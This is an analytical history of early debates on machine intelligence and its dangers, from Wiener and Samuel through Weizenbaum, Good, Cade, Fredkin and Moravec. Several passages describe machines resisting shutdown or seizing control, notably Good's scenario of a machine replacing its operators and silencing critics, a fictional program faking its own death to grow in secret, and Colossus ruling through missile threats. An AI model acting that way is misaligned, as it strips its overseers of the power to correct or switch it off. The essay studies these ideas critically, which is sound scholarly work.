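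Wiener also compared the machine with a slave. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and completely subservient, and he held that the two do not go together. His example was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. This argument is weaker than the one from the monkey's paw, which has no wishes of its own and obeys perfectly. The Greek had wishes before he was enslaved, but it isn't obvious that a machine would have any that its makers hadn't given it.

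### Handing over the decision

*God and Golem, Inc.* adds a reason why people might use such machines despite these objections. Wiener described a type of engineer or manager, the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with human beings because they are unreliable and wants quick, dependable subordinates who never answer back. Wiener suspected that he also wants something to blame. An army may issue some blank cartridges to a firing squad so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in the next war to ease his conscience similarly, and a machine that he cannot fully understand but believes to be objective would help him do so.

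Wiener worried that people would take a machine's advice too readily and for the wrong reason. His concern makes Good's 1962 joke that "impressive status-acquiring boxes" would get people to heed the machines seem less innocent.

Wiener also doubted the value of "failsafe" devices, which engineers design so that any breakdown will be harmless. For example, a pump that may fail should empty itself rather than explode. This works for a danger that somebody has already recognised, but he thought it was of very little use against an unrecognised one. A remote danger that could end the human race might not become apparent until it had arrived.

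Wiener did not want people to stop building machines, but proposed to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave to the computer what it does better. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert linguist choose. A medical machine could pick out signs for a doctor to consider, but if it completed the diagnosis by itself, he expected it sooner or later to cause much ill health and many deaths. He did not think machines would let people rest from thinking, and wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock". Anyone who gives a machine a goal has to foresee what will happen all the way to the end, which is harder than dealing with difficulties as they come.

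### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who had written the program that Wiener used as evidence, disputed Wiener's conclusion in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply, which begins "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer has specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

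This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. If machines have no will, they have no reason to resent their owners or outwit them, and Butler's prediction becomes much less convincing. Wiener had left his argument open to this reply by moving so quickly from clever slaves to the dominance of machines.

Samuel's argument does much less against the rest of Wiener's case. His term "subsidiary intentions" fairly describes the new weights in a learning program, which the machine derives by a rule that Samuel wrote. Yet he could know the rule perfectly and still not know what weights it would produce, or which move the program would play against him. Samuel was right that the programmer "put in" the results in the sense of supplying their causes, but people can rely on the machine only if the programmer also foresaw those results.

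He also did not answer Wiener's comparison to the monkey's paw, which likewise carries out an intention specified in advance. Wiener objected that people specify their intentions badly. A machine without a will is also just as fast, and the factory owner still waits just as long for his sales figures.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as showing "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and wrote that Wiener had not lived to see how far computers would prove him wrong. Two decades of useful computers are some evidence against Wiener's view, but he had predicted the worst results where a fast machine controlled something irreversible, and the ordinary business computers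 of 1981 were a poor test of that.

In the same comments, Samuel praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer, writing that the dangers of machines are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still true. It may be, but the bottle factory and the war game are also cases of human stupidity built into a machine. The two men disagreed less about how machines work than about how much damage such stupidity could do when machines acted on it at high speed.

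### ELIZA

Weizenbaum came to his objection through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It looked for key words in a typed sentence and used simple rules to turn it into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. This was a clever choice, because a therapist can answer a remark about somebody's mother by asking to hear more about the family, which takes no knowledge of the world. According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended the program as a platform for research into how people and machines converse, including how they interpret and misinterpret each other.

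Many people misunderstood Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions that shocked him. People wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language. Weizenbaum knew how simple the program was. If people confided in it, they would presumably confide in a better one, and he wanted to know whether they should.

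In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked whether users were really confused, or knew quite well that they were talking to themselves and found the exercise helpful. He compared it with reading a book. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that the method worked and was worth the money, and thought the answers so far were "speculative and anecdotal".

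### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum saw no way to set a limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He quoted *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to show this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), where he complained that the book was mistaken for one about what computers cannot do. He also thought it wrong to infer from present ignorance that computers would never do something. He argued that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but he thought it should not be given the task because it would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept.

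The book does not set this out very tidily. Buchanan (1976), in another *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to an informal argument:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, or to cause others to do so.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever part of human experience nobody can describe in a language.
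3. It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the first premise was harder to apply than it looks, because people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote. The conclusion also needs the premise that anyone who deals with a person without fully understanding them treats them as less than whole, and by that standard most doctors would be at fault when they are busy.

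Weizenbaum's remarks on surgeons suggest how he might have filled the gap. A surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient to be able to cut into living flesh. But Weizenbaum wrote that the surgeon should hold on, somewhere in his inner being, to his perception of the patient as a whole person. Many surgeons fail to do this, and a computer that lacks the perception cannot do it. On this reading, Weizenbaum objects to the relation between a patient and whatever is treating the patient, so a better success rate would not remove the objection.

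Weizenbaum also had a more practical worry, similar to Wiener's. He thought that programs often become so complicated that nobody understands the basis for their decisions, and that managers and physicians who use them no longer feel responsible for the results. Buchanan accepted this, but he thought competent managers would learn what a program could do and remain ready to override it. He also thought designers should make programs that can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He pointed out that, on an extreme version of Weizenbaum's view, the worst human decision-maker would be preferable to the best program.

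### McCarthy's attack

John McCarthy, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, had personal reasons to dislike the book. *More Weizenbaum* reprints a passage in which Weizenbaum quotes him as saying that people had not formalised every aspect of the real world only because they lacked "a sufficiently powerful logical calculus", and that he was working on the problem. Weizenbaum presents the remark as a symptom of the belief that life is only what a computer can compute.

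In a draft review of March 1976, McCarthy (1976) treated Weizenbaum's book as an attack on science. He wrote that Weizenbaum was using computers to support social critics such as Lewis Mumford, who thought the scientific view of the world morally wrong. He also complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy thought the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology.

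Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy had misread most of his main points. He objected to treating science, or any other system, as the only legitimate way of seeing the world, not to science itself. He accepted one of the points on McCarthy's list, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He wrote that McCarthy could not see what was wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, but does harm as well. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that this image of what a person is would badly damage human culture.

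McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If a cure must leave the patient whole, doctors can look for harm with the usual tests for side effects, as McCarthy proposed. Such tests could show whether patients had begun to think of themselves as objects, but they would be much less likely to detect a slow change in how everybody else thought about human beings, which was the larger part of Weizenbaum's fear. Weizenbaum, however, gave McCarthy no way to find out whether that change was happening.

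McCarthy also denied that different experience must prevent a computer from understanding people. He argued that people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can do without much of the usual sensory input. But a deaf and blind child still has a human body and people who look after it, and a computer has neither. Lederberg, who had little patience with most of Weizenbaum's book, was persuaded by its argument about experience. He thought that human compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, and in particular of having shared love.

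McCarthy made a stronger objection when he asked who would apply the rules. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity. He feared that vague moral standards would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. Weizenbaum's answer in the book was that each scientist should have the courage to refuse when an inner voice tells him something is wrong. This did not reassure Buchanan, since nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him. It offers hardly any protection in the case of a machine like Good's, because one laboratory's refusal would not bind the next.

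McCarthy also conceded some points. He withdrew his statement that science is the main source of knowledge, and he thought work on a computer psychotherapist premature. Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, sent him *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), in which he praised McCarthy's review but found important concerns in the book behind "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". In September, however, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify the review, or, as he would put it himself, to correct it.

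### Which rescuers the objections threaten

Wiener's argument is strongest against using a machine as a ruler. A ruler acts on a whole society, often irreversibly, and its subjects may be unable to correct a badly chosen purpose. An adviser is safer because people can still reject its advice. Wiener's plans for translation and medicine depend on this protection, which disappears when the adviser is much faster or cleverer than the people it advises, or when they are glad to let it decide. Lederberg thought people should treat a complex program as an experiment and trust it only after experience. That is sensible for a program that advises doctors, but Wiener had explained why nobody could gather the same experience with nuclear war.

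Wiener also argued that a provider could do great harm by giving people something they sincerely wanted. At a dinner, he heard a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, discuss a medical attack on old age that might postpone death indefinitely. The idea terrified him. He already considered overpopulation the most serious danger facing mankind, and he did not think humanity could long survive if medicine prolonged every life. He thought doctors would then have to decide whose lives to end, and patients would come to see them as executioners. Good had relied on the machines' advice to deal with overpopulation.

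Wiener was more receptive to joining people with machines. He belonged to a group working on artificial hands that pick up electrical signals from the remaining forearm muscles, and he thought engineers could also add abilities that no human body has. He thought it conceivable, though perhaps never practical, to send a human being over a telegraph line. He said less about machines as humanity's successors, although he described how machines might reproduce with small variations and so evolve. His warning about the purposes given to machines would apply to successors too, since they could faithfully carry on a culture's stated aims but lose what people had valued in it.

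Weizenbaum's objection applies to machine rulers even if they govern well, and to machine advisers whenever the problem is a human one. *Judging Computation* quotes his later fear that people would increasingly turn over "social and political problems" to computers, which was the purpose of Good's proposed oracle at the United Nations. The objection also applies to machines that provide care or therapy, but not to those that only make goods. McCarthy's questions to him suggest that he thought it immoral to couple an animal's brain to a computer, so he would probably not have welcomed a merger of humans and machines. He later attacked Moravec's hopes for machine successors.

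Buchanan quotes Weizenbaum as urging scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". This rule would stop Good's project whatever the machine was for, because an intelligence explosion fits the description. Good himself could not guess what principles the later machines would devise. Buchanan objected that the rule would also forbid almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport. A narrower rule, limited to side effects that could destroy humanity, would avoid most of this difficulty and still cover Good's machine. Good could have replied that refusing to build the machine might be just as irreversible if survival really did depend on it, but he would have had to name the danger that made it necessary.

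## Machine rule and Good's own doubts, 1966 to 1998

C. Maxwell Cade's *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966) came out the year after Good's paper. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, Cade argued that governments might build Good's machine even if nobody's survival depended on it, because each would fear what a rival could do with one. Good had wanted a single machine under the United Nations to advise people, but Cade expected competition to turn such machines into rulers, whatever the governments had intended.

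### From advice to orders

Cade thought that only a major national effort could produce a machine with superhuman thinking ability. A government that had paid for one would want to get the most out of it, so it would use the machine to make major policy decisions. Cade saw an "awful dilemma" here. The government could keep information from the machine, which would then make worse political and economic decisions, or it could keep nothing back and in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement.

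The second half of this dilemma overlooks that a machine could have all the information and still have no authority. Senior civil servants often know more than the minister they serve, but the minister is still in charge because he can refuse their advice.

Ministers still have the right to refuse a machine's advice, but using that right puts them at a disadvantage against rival governments. Suppose a machine gives correct advice on 90 yes-or-no decisions out of 100, and ministers overrule it 20 times without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. On average they will reverse 18 correct decisions and 2 wrong ones, leaving 74 correct decisions instead of 90. A rival government that always obeys its own machine will do better.

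Cade believed that any major nation led by "a superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world. The other major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to those that had already done so. This could happen even if nobody wanted it. Suppose each of two governments would most like to be the only one with a machine in charge. Its second choice is for both to keep human rule, its third is for both to give it up, and its last is to be the only one without a machine. Each government does better by handing over control, whatever its rival does, so both hand it over and get their third choice instead of their second.

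Cade took a good deal for granted. Wise decisions do not by themselves supply soldiers or oil, so a well-advised nation might gain power slowly enough for its rivals to respond. He also thought somebody was bound to build the machine, if not in the West then where people were "more accustomed to iron dictatorships". But a dictator has more to lose by giving up control than an elected minister, who expects to leave office anyway.

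Cade expected the process to end with one dictatorship over the whole Earth. This is close to the world government that Good had thought his machines might bring about, and it would presumably end wars between states. But in the passage Cade treats the dictatorship as a fate that nations cannot avoid, not as a rescue.

D. F. Jones put the same rivalry into his novel *Colossus*, also from 1966. The Americans give a computer control of their missiles so that no frightened or mistaken person can start a war. The Soviet Union has built a similar machine. The two computers link up, as Good had imagined in 1962 when he wrote "Oracles of the world unite!", and impose peace by threatening to fire the missiles. The American computer prevents a war between the superpowers, as its builders intended. But people now live under the threat of the same weapons and can no longer negotiate with the computers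 that control them.

### Fredkin's machine to catch other machines

Researchers still hoped for a more attractive peace than this. Darrach (1970) reported a forecast by Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky expected it to reach genius level a few months later and to have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought this timetable too hopeful and said they needed 15 years, but all agreed that such a machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty. Better science can make everybody richer, but it may not end war, because two governments can understand each other perfectly and still want the same territory. Minsky also warned that "man's limited mind" might be unable to control such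 machines.

Edward Fredkin, also at MIT, worried about them more than most of his colleagues did. The Air Force sent Fredkin, a college dropout, to MIT in 1956 to learn about computers so that he could help test SAGE, a computerised air-defence system (Wright 1988, *Did the Universe Just Happen?*). He later made a fortune from machines that read data off film, and in 1971 he became head of Project MAC, MIT's main computing laboratory.

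Fredkin told Pamela McCorduck, for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), that humanity might survive dangers such as thermonuclear war and new biological hazards, but probably only if many people consciously tried to avoid disaster. He did not expect people to have much conversation with the machines, because in the time it took to ask two of them what they were talking about, they would exchange more words than all the people who have ever lived, and could only answer "Things in general".

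Fredkin also disagreed with Cade's assumption that only a nation could afford the machine. He said that five dollars now bought a better computer than five million had bought twenty years before. He expected that a paper boy would one day be able to buy enough computing power with a month's savings. Some lone genius might then build a superintelligence in private, and a treaty between the great powers would not stop him.

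Fredkin thought that only another artificial intelligence could find out what this person was doing, so society would need one for its own protection. Unlike Good in 1965, Fredkin at least named the danger. But the technology itself creates this danger, so it is a reason to build a superintelligence only if somebody else will build one regardless. Fredkin was sure that somebody would, and he thought the Russians were already working hard on it. His colleagues found the subject annoying and told him to wait until it was more obvious that the machines were coming. He thought that would be too late, because a machine might make in hours the progress that had taken human societies tens of thousands of years.

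### Good on switching the machine off

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and expected a superintelligent machine within a few decades. He still saw machines as possible peacemakers, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. But he now also wanted an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. His call for an association seems to have led to nothing at the time.

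His reason was that the repercussions would be enormous, "good or bad", so the subject deserved attention even if the machine was unlikely to come soon. In 1965 he had used similar reasoning about large stakes and small probabilities to justify paying for the machine. This reasoning better supports studying safeguards, which costs very little and is worth doing whether the machine is more likely to help or to harm.

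Good then took up the suggestion that people could stay in control by being ready to switch off the power. In the passage that lukeprog reprints, he described how a machine might get round this:

1. It recommends who should be appointed as its operators, and recommends paying them well.
2. It selects older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces the operators with robots.
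4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, and if necessary it has them imprisoned or executed.

In the early steps, the machine only gives advice about staffing, and a sensible manager might accept each recommendation on its merits. By the time the advice looks sinister, nobody who could switch the machine off wants to. Wiener had worried that a machine's owner would not know when to stop it, whereas Good's operators might know and still do nothing.

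In this passage Good does not explain why the machine would mind being switched off, something Samuel would have called impossible because a machine has no will. A machine can have a reason to resist without fearing death, because it can hardly achieve any aim once the power is off. Thomas J. Ryan used this idea in his novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a program that spreads from computer to computer and comes to protect itself and acquire resources as a means to its other ends. It eventually fakes its own death so that people will believe they have shut it down and it can grow in secret.

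Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians", returning to his 1959 advice about giving machines the right aims. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds. Voters can watch a politician because he is about as clever as they are, and because newspapers and rivals have reasons to expose him. In Good's story, the machine silences the people who would have exposed it.

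### A zombie world

Good also considered what would be lost if machines took over and humans became extinct. He thought a society of machines might carry on in complex and interesting ways, but that it would apparently be pointless if nobody was there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, "there would be only a zombie world".

He then compared this world with the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury. He judged that the total utility of such a society, meaning all its happiness minus all its suffering, had been negative. A society of unconscious machines has neither happiness nor suffering, so its utility is zero, which is better. If 90 people each have a utility of −2 and 10 people each have a utility of +5, for example, the total is −180 + 50, or −130, so by this measure an empty planet would also be better than their society.

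Good limited the claim to such societies "while in the condition described", an important qualification because a society may later improve. If the same hundred people suffer at −130 a year for a century, but their descendants then live at +200 a year for another century, the two centuries add up to +7,000. Extinction during the first century would have prevented the second. Good also compared the zombie world with some of the worst societies in history. Compared with an ordinary happy society, or with the utopia he had mentioned in 1959, the zombie world would be an enormous loss.

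The passage still weakens the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, because it makes survival valuable only if the survivors have lives worth living. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will be humanity's successors. If the machines feel nothing, they may preserve every book and theorem with nobody to enjoy them. If they can feel, as Good thought possible, their society could be much better than a zombie world, or worse.

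### Lukasiewicz's "may"

In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence almost word for word in *The Ignorance Explosion*, but wrote that human survival "may depend" on building the machine early. He added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant, or develop another form of life.

The small change of wording removes most of the case for haste. Let *p* be the probability that humanity perishes without the machine, and *q* the probability that it perishes because of the machine. If we make the generous assumption that a machine that turns out well removes every other danger, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − *p* without the machine and 1 − *q* with it. Building it therefore helps only if *q* is smaller than *p*. If survival depends on the machine, as Good wrote, *p* is 1, and the machine is worth building even when *q* is 0.9. But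 if *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, building it cuts the chance of survival from 70 to 50 per cent.

Lukasiewicz offered no figures and doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict what such a machine would do, though he admitted that the temptation to speculate was irresistible. If he was right about prediction, nobody can reliably estimate *q*. That makes Good's confidence hard to justify, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of disaster either.

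### Asking the machine about ethics

Good was still looking for a way to make the machine safe in 1982, when he wrote about ethical machines. Building good values into a machine requires knowing what good values are, and Good observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems. He cautiously suggested that people might build the superintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve those problems, an approach "that cannot be ruled out".

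If the machine's ethics are supposed to make it safe, the plan is circular in much the same way as Good's 1965 idea of asking the machine how to control it. People would need the answer before they switched the machine on, because a machine with bad values might act on them before anyone asked.

Designers might not need a complete theory of ethics to build a machine that answers questions safely, because it would only have to be truthful and do nothing else. People can accept a proof from a mathematician whose character they dislike because they can check it line by line, but they have no comparable way to check an answer in ethics. If philosophers have failed to agree for 2,500 years, some of them would probably reject the correct answer when the machine gave it, and others might accept a wrong one that it argued well.

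Fredkin had raised a more practical objection to McCarthy's similar idea that people should ask an artificial intelligence what to do. He told McCorduck that the idea presumes "the good guys have it first". A government that built the machine to defeat its rivals would be unlikely to start by asking it about moral philosophy.

### From survival to extinction

By 1998 Good had come to think that such rivalry would decide the matter. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat had counted Good among the optimists until he visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, some time after Good died in 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, remembered that Good had changed his mind, and she gave Barrat a copy of the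 biography.

In the note, Good quoted the first sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He called people lemmings and added that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image".

By the corrected sentence, Good evidently meant that the machine would cause human extinction. The literal reading, that extinction depends on building the machine early, is more optimistic than he can have intended, because it implies that people would be safe if they didn't build it.

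Good's view of competition had changed completely. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle the rivalry between their makers by joining together. By 1998 he thought rivalry made the machines unstoppable, which is close to what Cade had argued in 1966 and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge in 1993. The god from the machine, which in 1962 was going to give sensible advice, was now to be made in man's own image. It might therefore share the faults that had made people want rescuing, though Good did not say so.

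Good gave no sign of doubting the intelligence explosion, or that the machine would be powerful enough to decide humanity's fate. In the sentences Barrat quotes, he does not explain why a machine takeover should lead to extinction. Machines could take over without killing everybody, as they do in *Colossus*. The quotation is a few lines from an autobiographical note, and it is better evidence of what Good had come to fear than of what is likely to happen.

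The word "cannot" is probably too strong as well. Rival governments have sometimes agreed to give up dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But the Soviet Union then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years, and a laboratory full of computers would be at least as easy to pass off as harmless.

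## Hans Moravec on intelligent machines as humanity's successors, 1978 to 1988

By 1998 Good feared that machines would take over and humanity would die out. The roboticist Hans Moravec had expected much the same takeover for twenty years, and he thought people should welcome it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that intelligent robots will be humanity's offspring, that they will inherit the universe, and that a culture that refuses to build them will eventually perish. He named five dangers that made building them necessary, while Good had never said what danger made his own machine necessary.

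Moravec came to the subject through robotics. He spent most of the 1970s at Stanford trying to get a machine with a camera to find its way across a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet, as he told Charles Platt for *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile in *Wired*. McCarthy, who was also at Stanford, thought that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec recalls disagreeing because he thought computers needed about a million times more power (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec, 1998). He argued this in an essay that he kept rewriting, and in 1978 the science-fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version called *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He reused much of it in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) and in his 1988 book.

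### Outnumbered in space

Moravec expected machines to overtake people first in space. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed large orbiting colonies, and Moravec agreed that people would live in them. But people need air, warmth and shielding from radiation there, which machines mostly do without. He pointed out that Apollo had put people on the moon for $40 billion, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Robots could mine the asteroids, run on sunlight and build more robots. If they built robots faster than old ones wore out, their numbers would grow exponentially.

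Suppose a colony starts with 1,000 people and 1,000 robots, and the number of people doubles every 50 years while the number of robots doubles every 5. After a century there are 4,000 people and about a billion robots. Nobody has died early and the human population has quadrupled, but people make up only about four in every million members of the colony.

Moravec accepted that the human population might not shrink. But in the *Analog* essay he called the human part of a society of people and machines "a parasitic drag" and expected societies with a smaller share of people to expand faster. He thought that once machines surpassed people in intelligence, they would use their discoveries to make themselves even more intelligent, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

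Moravec expected people to die out, not just fall behind, because even benevolent machines would be "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", able to do everything people do for a living at lower cost. A species that loses such a competition often disappears. But people would start out owning the machines they competed with, and Moravec himself later proposed that robot industries should support everyone in retirement.

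### The virus and the asteroid

Moravec asked why anyone would rush into an era of intelligent machines if they were so threatening. He gave his answer on pages 100 and 101 of *Mind Children*, in a passage that lukeprog reprints and that closely follows the essays of 1978. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Intelligent machines threaten human existence, because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition with them.
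2. Chance disasters threaten it too. In time a virus that nobody can stop will evolve, a major asteroid will strike, the sun will expand, invaders will come from the stars, or a black hole will swallow the galaxy.
3. Large, varied and competent cultures are better at noticing outside dangers and dealing with them.
4. The larger disasters happen less often than the smaller ones.
5. A culture that grows fast enough therefore has "a finite chance of surviving forever".
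6. So people have very little choice about building the machines, if their culture is to remain viable.

In 1978 Moravec had the sun exploding as a nova. By 1988 it would merely expand, which is what astronomers expect.

The fifth step can hold, because a culture that faces some risk of destruction in every century may still survive for ever if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk stays at 1 per cent per century, the culture has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000, and its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent. But if it falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level in successive centuries, and so on, the chance of survival still shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. Moravec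 wrote "rapidly enough", which is correct, but he gave no reason to think that any real culture could grow at the necessary rate.

He also counted only "external dangers". A larger and more competent culture can deflect bigger asteroids, but it can also make bigger bombs and deadlier viruses. The machines in the first step are themselves a danger created by competence. Growth could therefore raise the total risk while lowering the risk from outside.

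The disasters on his list give little reason to hurry either. The sun will take billions of years to expand. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, the chance of such a strike in any given thousand years is about 1 in 100,000. People could spend a thousand years learning to make the machines safe and add very little to their risk from asteroids. The virus is more pressing, but better medicine might deal with it, and robots that are immune to it would not cure the people who caught it.

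Moravec's real reason for haste was competition. He wrote in 1978 that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon succumb to the Soviet military or to its trading partners, and that if the whole human race stopped, by "some evil and unlikely miracle", it would almost certainly go extinct in the long run. Cade had made a similar argument about rival governments in 1966 but regarded the outcome as a trap. Even if competition means that somebody will build the machines, the rest of humanity may not be glad of it.

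Lukeprog introduces the passage as an argument that people may need to rush towards artificial intelligence, despite the threat it poses, to reduce other threats to their existence. Moravec's argument closely resembles the explicit comparison that later writers on existential risk made between the danger of building the machine and the danger of not building it. Lukasiewicz's "may" had left that comparison open. The arguments differ in what has to survive. Moravec wrote that "our culture" must remain viable, and a culture carried on by machines would meet that condition with no human beings left. If survival means that people survive, the first step of his argument counts heavily against his conclusion.

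### A genetic takeover

Moravec could call this survival because he thought of humanity largely as a body of information. He took the term "genetic takeover" from a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the earliest living things stored inherited information in clay crystals, and that organic molecules later replaced the crystals in this role. Tim Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, traces the term from Cairns-Smith to Moravec. Moravec also used it in the full title of *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), a chapter in a book on artificial life.

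In Moravec's version, DNA once carried almost everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans added a second inheritance, the knowledge they keep in their nervous systems, in libraries and now in computers. It changes much faster than genes do, and printing sped it up further. People still have to maintain it, but machines do more of the work each year. The takeover will be complete, and human DNA will be "out of a job", as Moravec put it, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

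The name was new in the 1980s, but the idea was already in the *Analog* essay. There Moravec contrasted human evolution through DNA, sex and personal death with machine evolution through intelligence, language, science and technology, which is so much faster that biology seems to stand still.

The comparison with clay is not very encouraging. If Cairns-Smith was right, organic life replaced clay completely, and no plant or animal today preserves anything recognisable of the information the clay stored. A takeover favours whatever copies itself most successfully, which may not be what humans would want to keep.

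Moravec became more confident that intelligent machines would preserve what people consider important. In the *Analog* essay he wrote that a machine society could take all of this along, including the information in people's minds and genes, and "probably should" for its own benefit. In *The Endless Frontier* he wrote that it "will certainly" do so, but gave no further reason. He thought the machines could use the information to reconstitute a whole human community if the occasion arose. They might also keep it in storage forever, in which case only a record of humanity would remain.

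### The surgeon and the button

Moravec called people who personally want to keep up with the machines "the egomaniacs among us". For them he proposed uploading, which means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. He rejected genetic engineering because it would mean building robots out of protein, a poor material for use away from Earth. He also preferred uploading to transplanting a brain into a manufactured body, which would leave the person with the same limited brain.

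In the 1978 version, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who stays awake throughout:

1. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that behaves as the clump does.
2. It runs fine wires to the clump so that the program receives the same inputs, and the patient helps check the results.
3. It gives the patient a button that temporarily connects the program to the rest of the brain in place of the clump.
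4. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the neurons.
5. It repeats the process until the skull is empty, then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

Moravec estimated that the brain has 40 billion neurons, or 400 million clumps of 100, so a surgeon who replaced one clump every second would need more than twelve years. In the book, the surgeon works layer by layer. The story is attractive because the patient never loses consciousness and no single step looks like death. According to Platt, Moravec had posed a simpler version to a fellow pupil at high school, asking at what point a person would stop being human if somebody replaced the neurons one at a time with artificial parts.

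After uploading, the patient could think a thousand times faster, keep spare copies in case of accidents and travel by laser beam. Moravec also expected people to exchange memories and skills until the idea of a separate self became "fuzzy", so on his account uploading would preserve people as distinct individuals only for a time.

Uploading saves the patient only if a person is a pattern of activity that any suitable machine can run. Moravec believed this and called the rest "jelly". But if the surgeon completed the simulation and left the brain alone, two minds would have the same memories, and the one on the operating table would be unlikely to agree to die because the other was doing well. Moravec accepted that there could be several versions of one person, which makes it harder to see why the survival of one should console another.

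McCarthy refereed the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing it but wanted Moravec to be franker about the "wishful thinking" in his plans for tiny computers. He also suggested that Moravec might expand "What Am I?", the chapter on personal identity. This was good advice, because the hope of saving individuals depends on that chapter.

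### Penrose on the patient who fades away

The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose found the operation "horrific". In *Matter Over Mind*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Penrose (1990) argued that a patient might not notice losing a small part of the brain. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and awareness might disappear, whatever the computer went on to do.

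This is a serious objection to the button. If the program sends exactly the signals that the missing neurons would have sent, the rest of the brain responds as before, and the patient reports no difference whether or not the program has taken over that part of the patient's awareness. Moravec can therefore use the test to catch a faulty program, but not to find out whether a perfect one is conscious.

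Penrose complained that Moravec had treated a disputed view of the mind as settled. Penrose set out three positions a reasonable person might hold, each with different consequences for the idea of machine successors.
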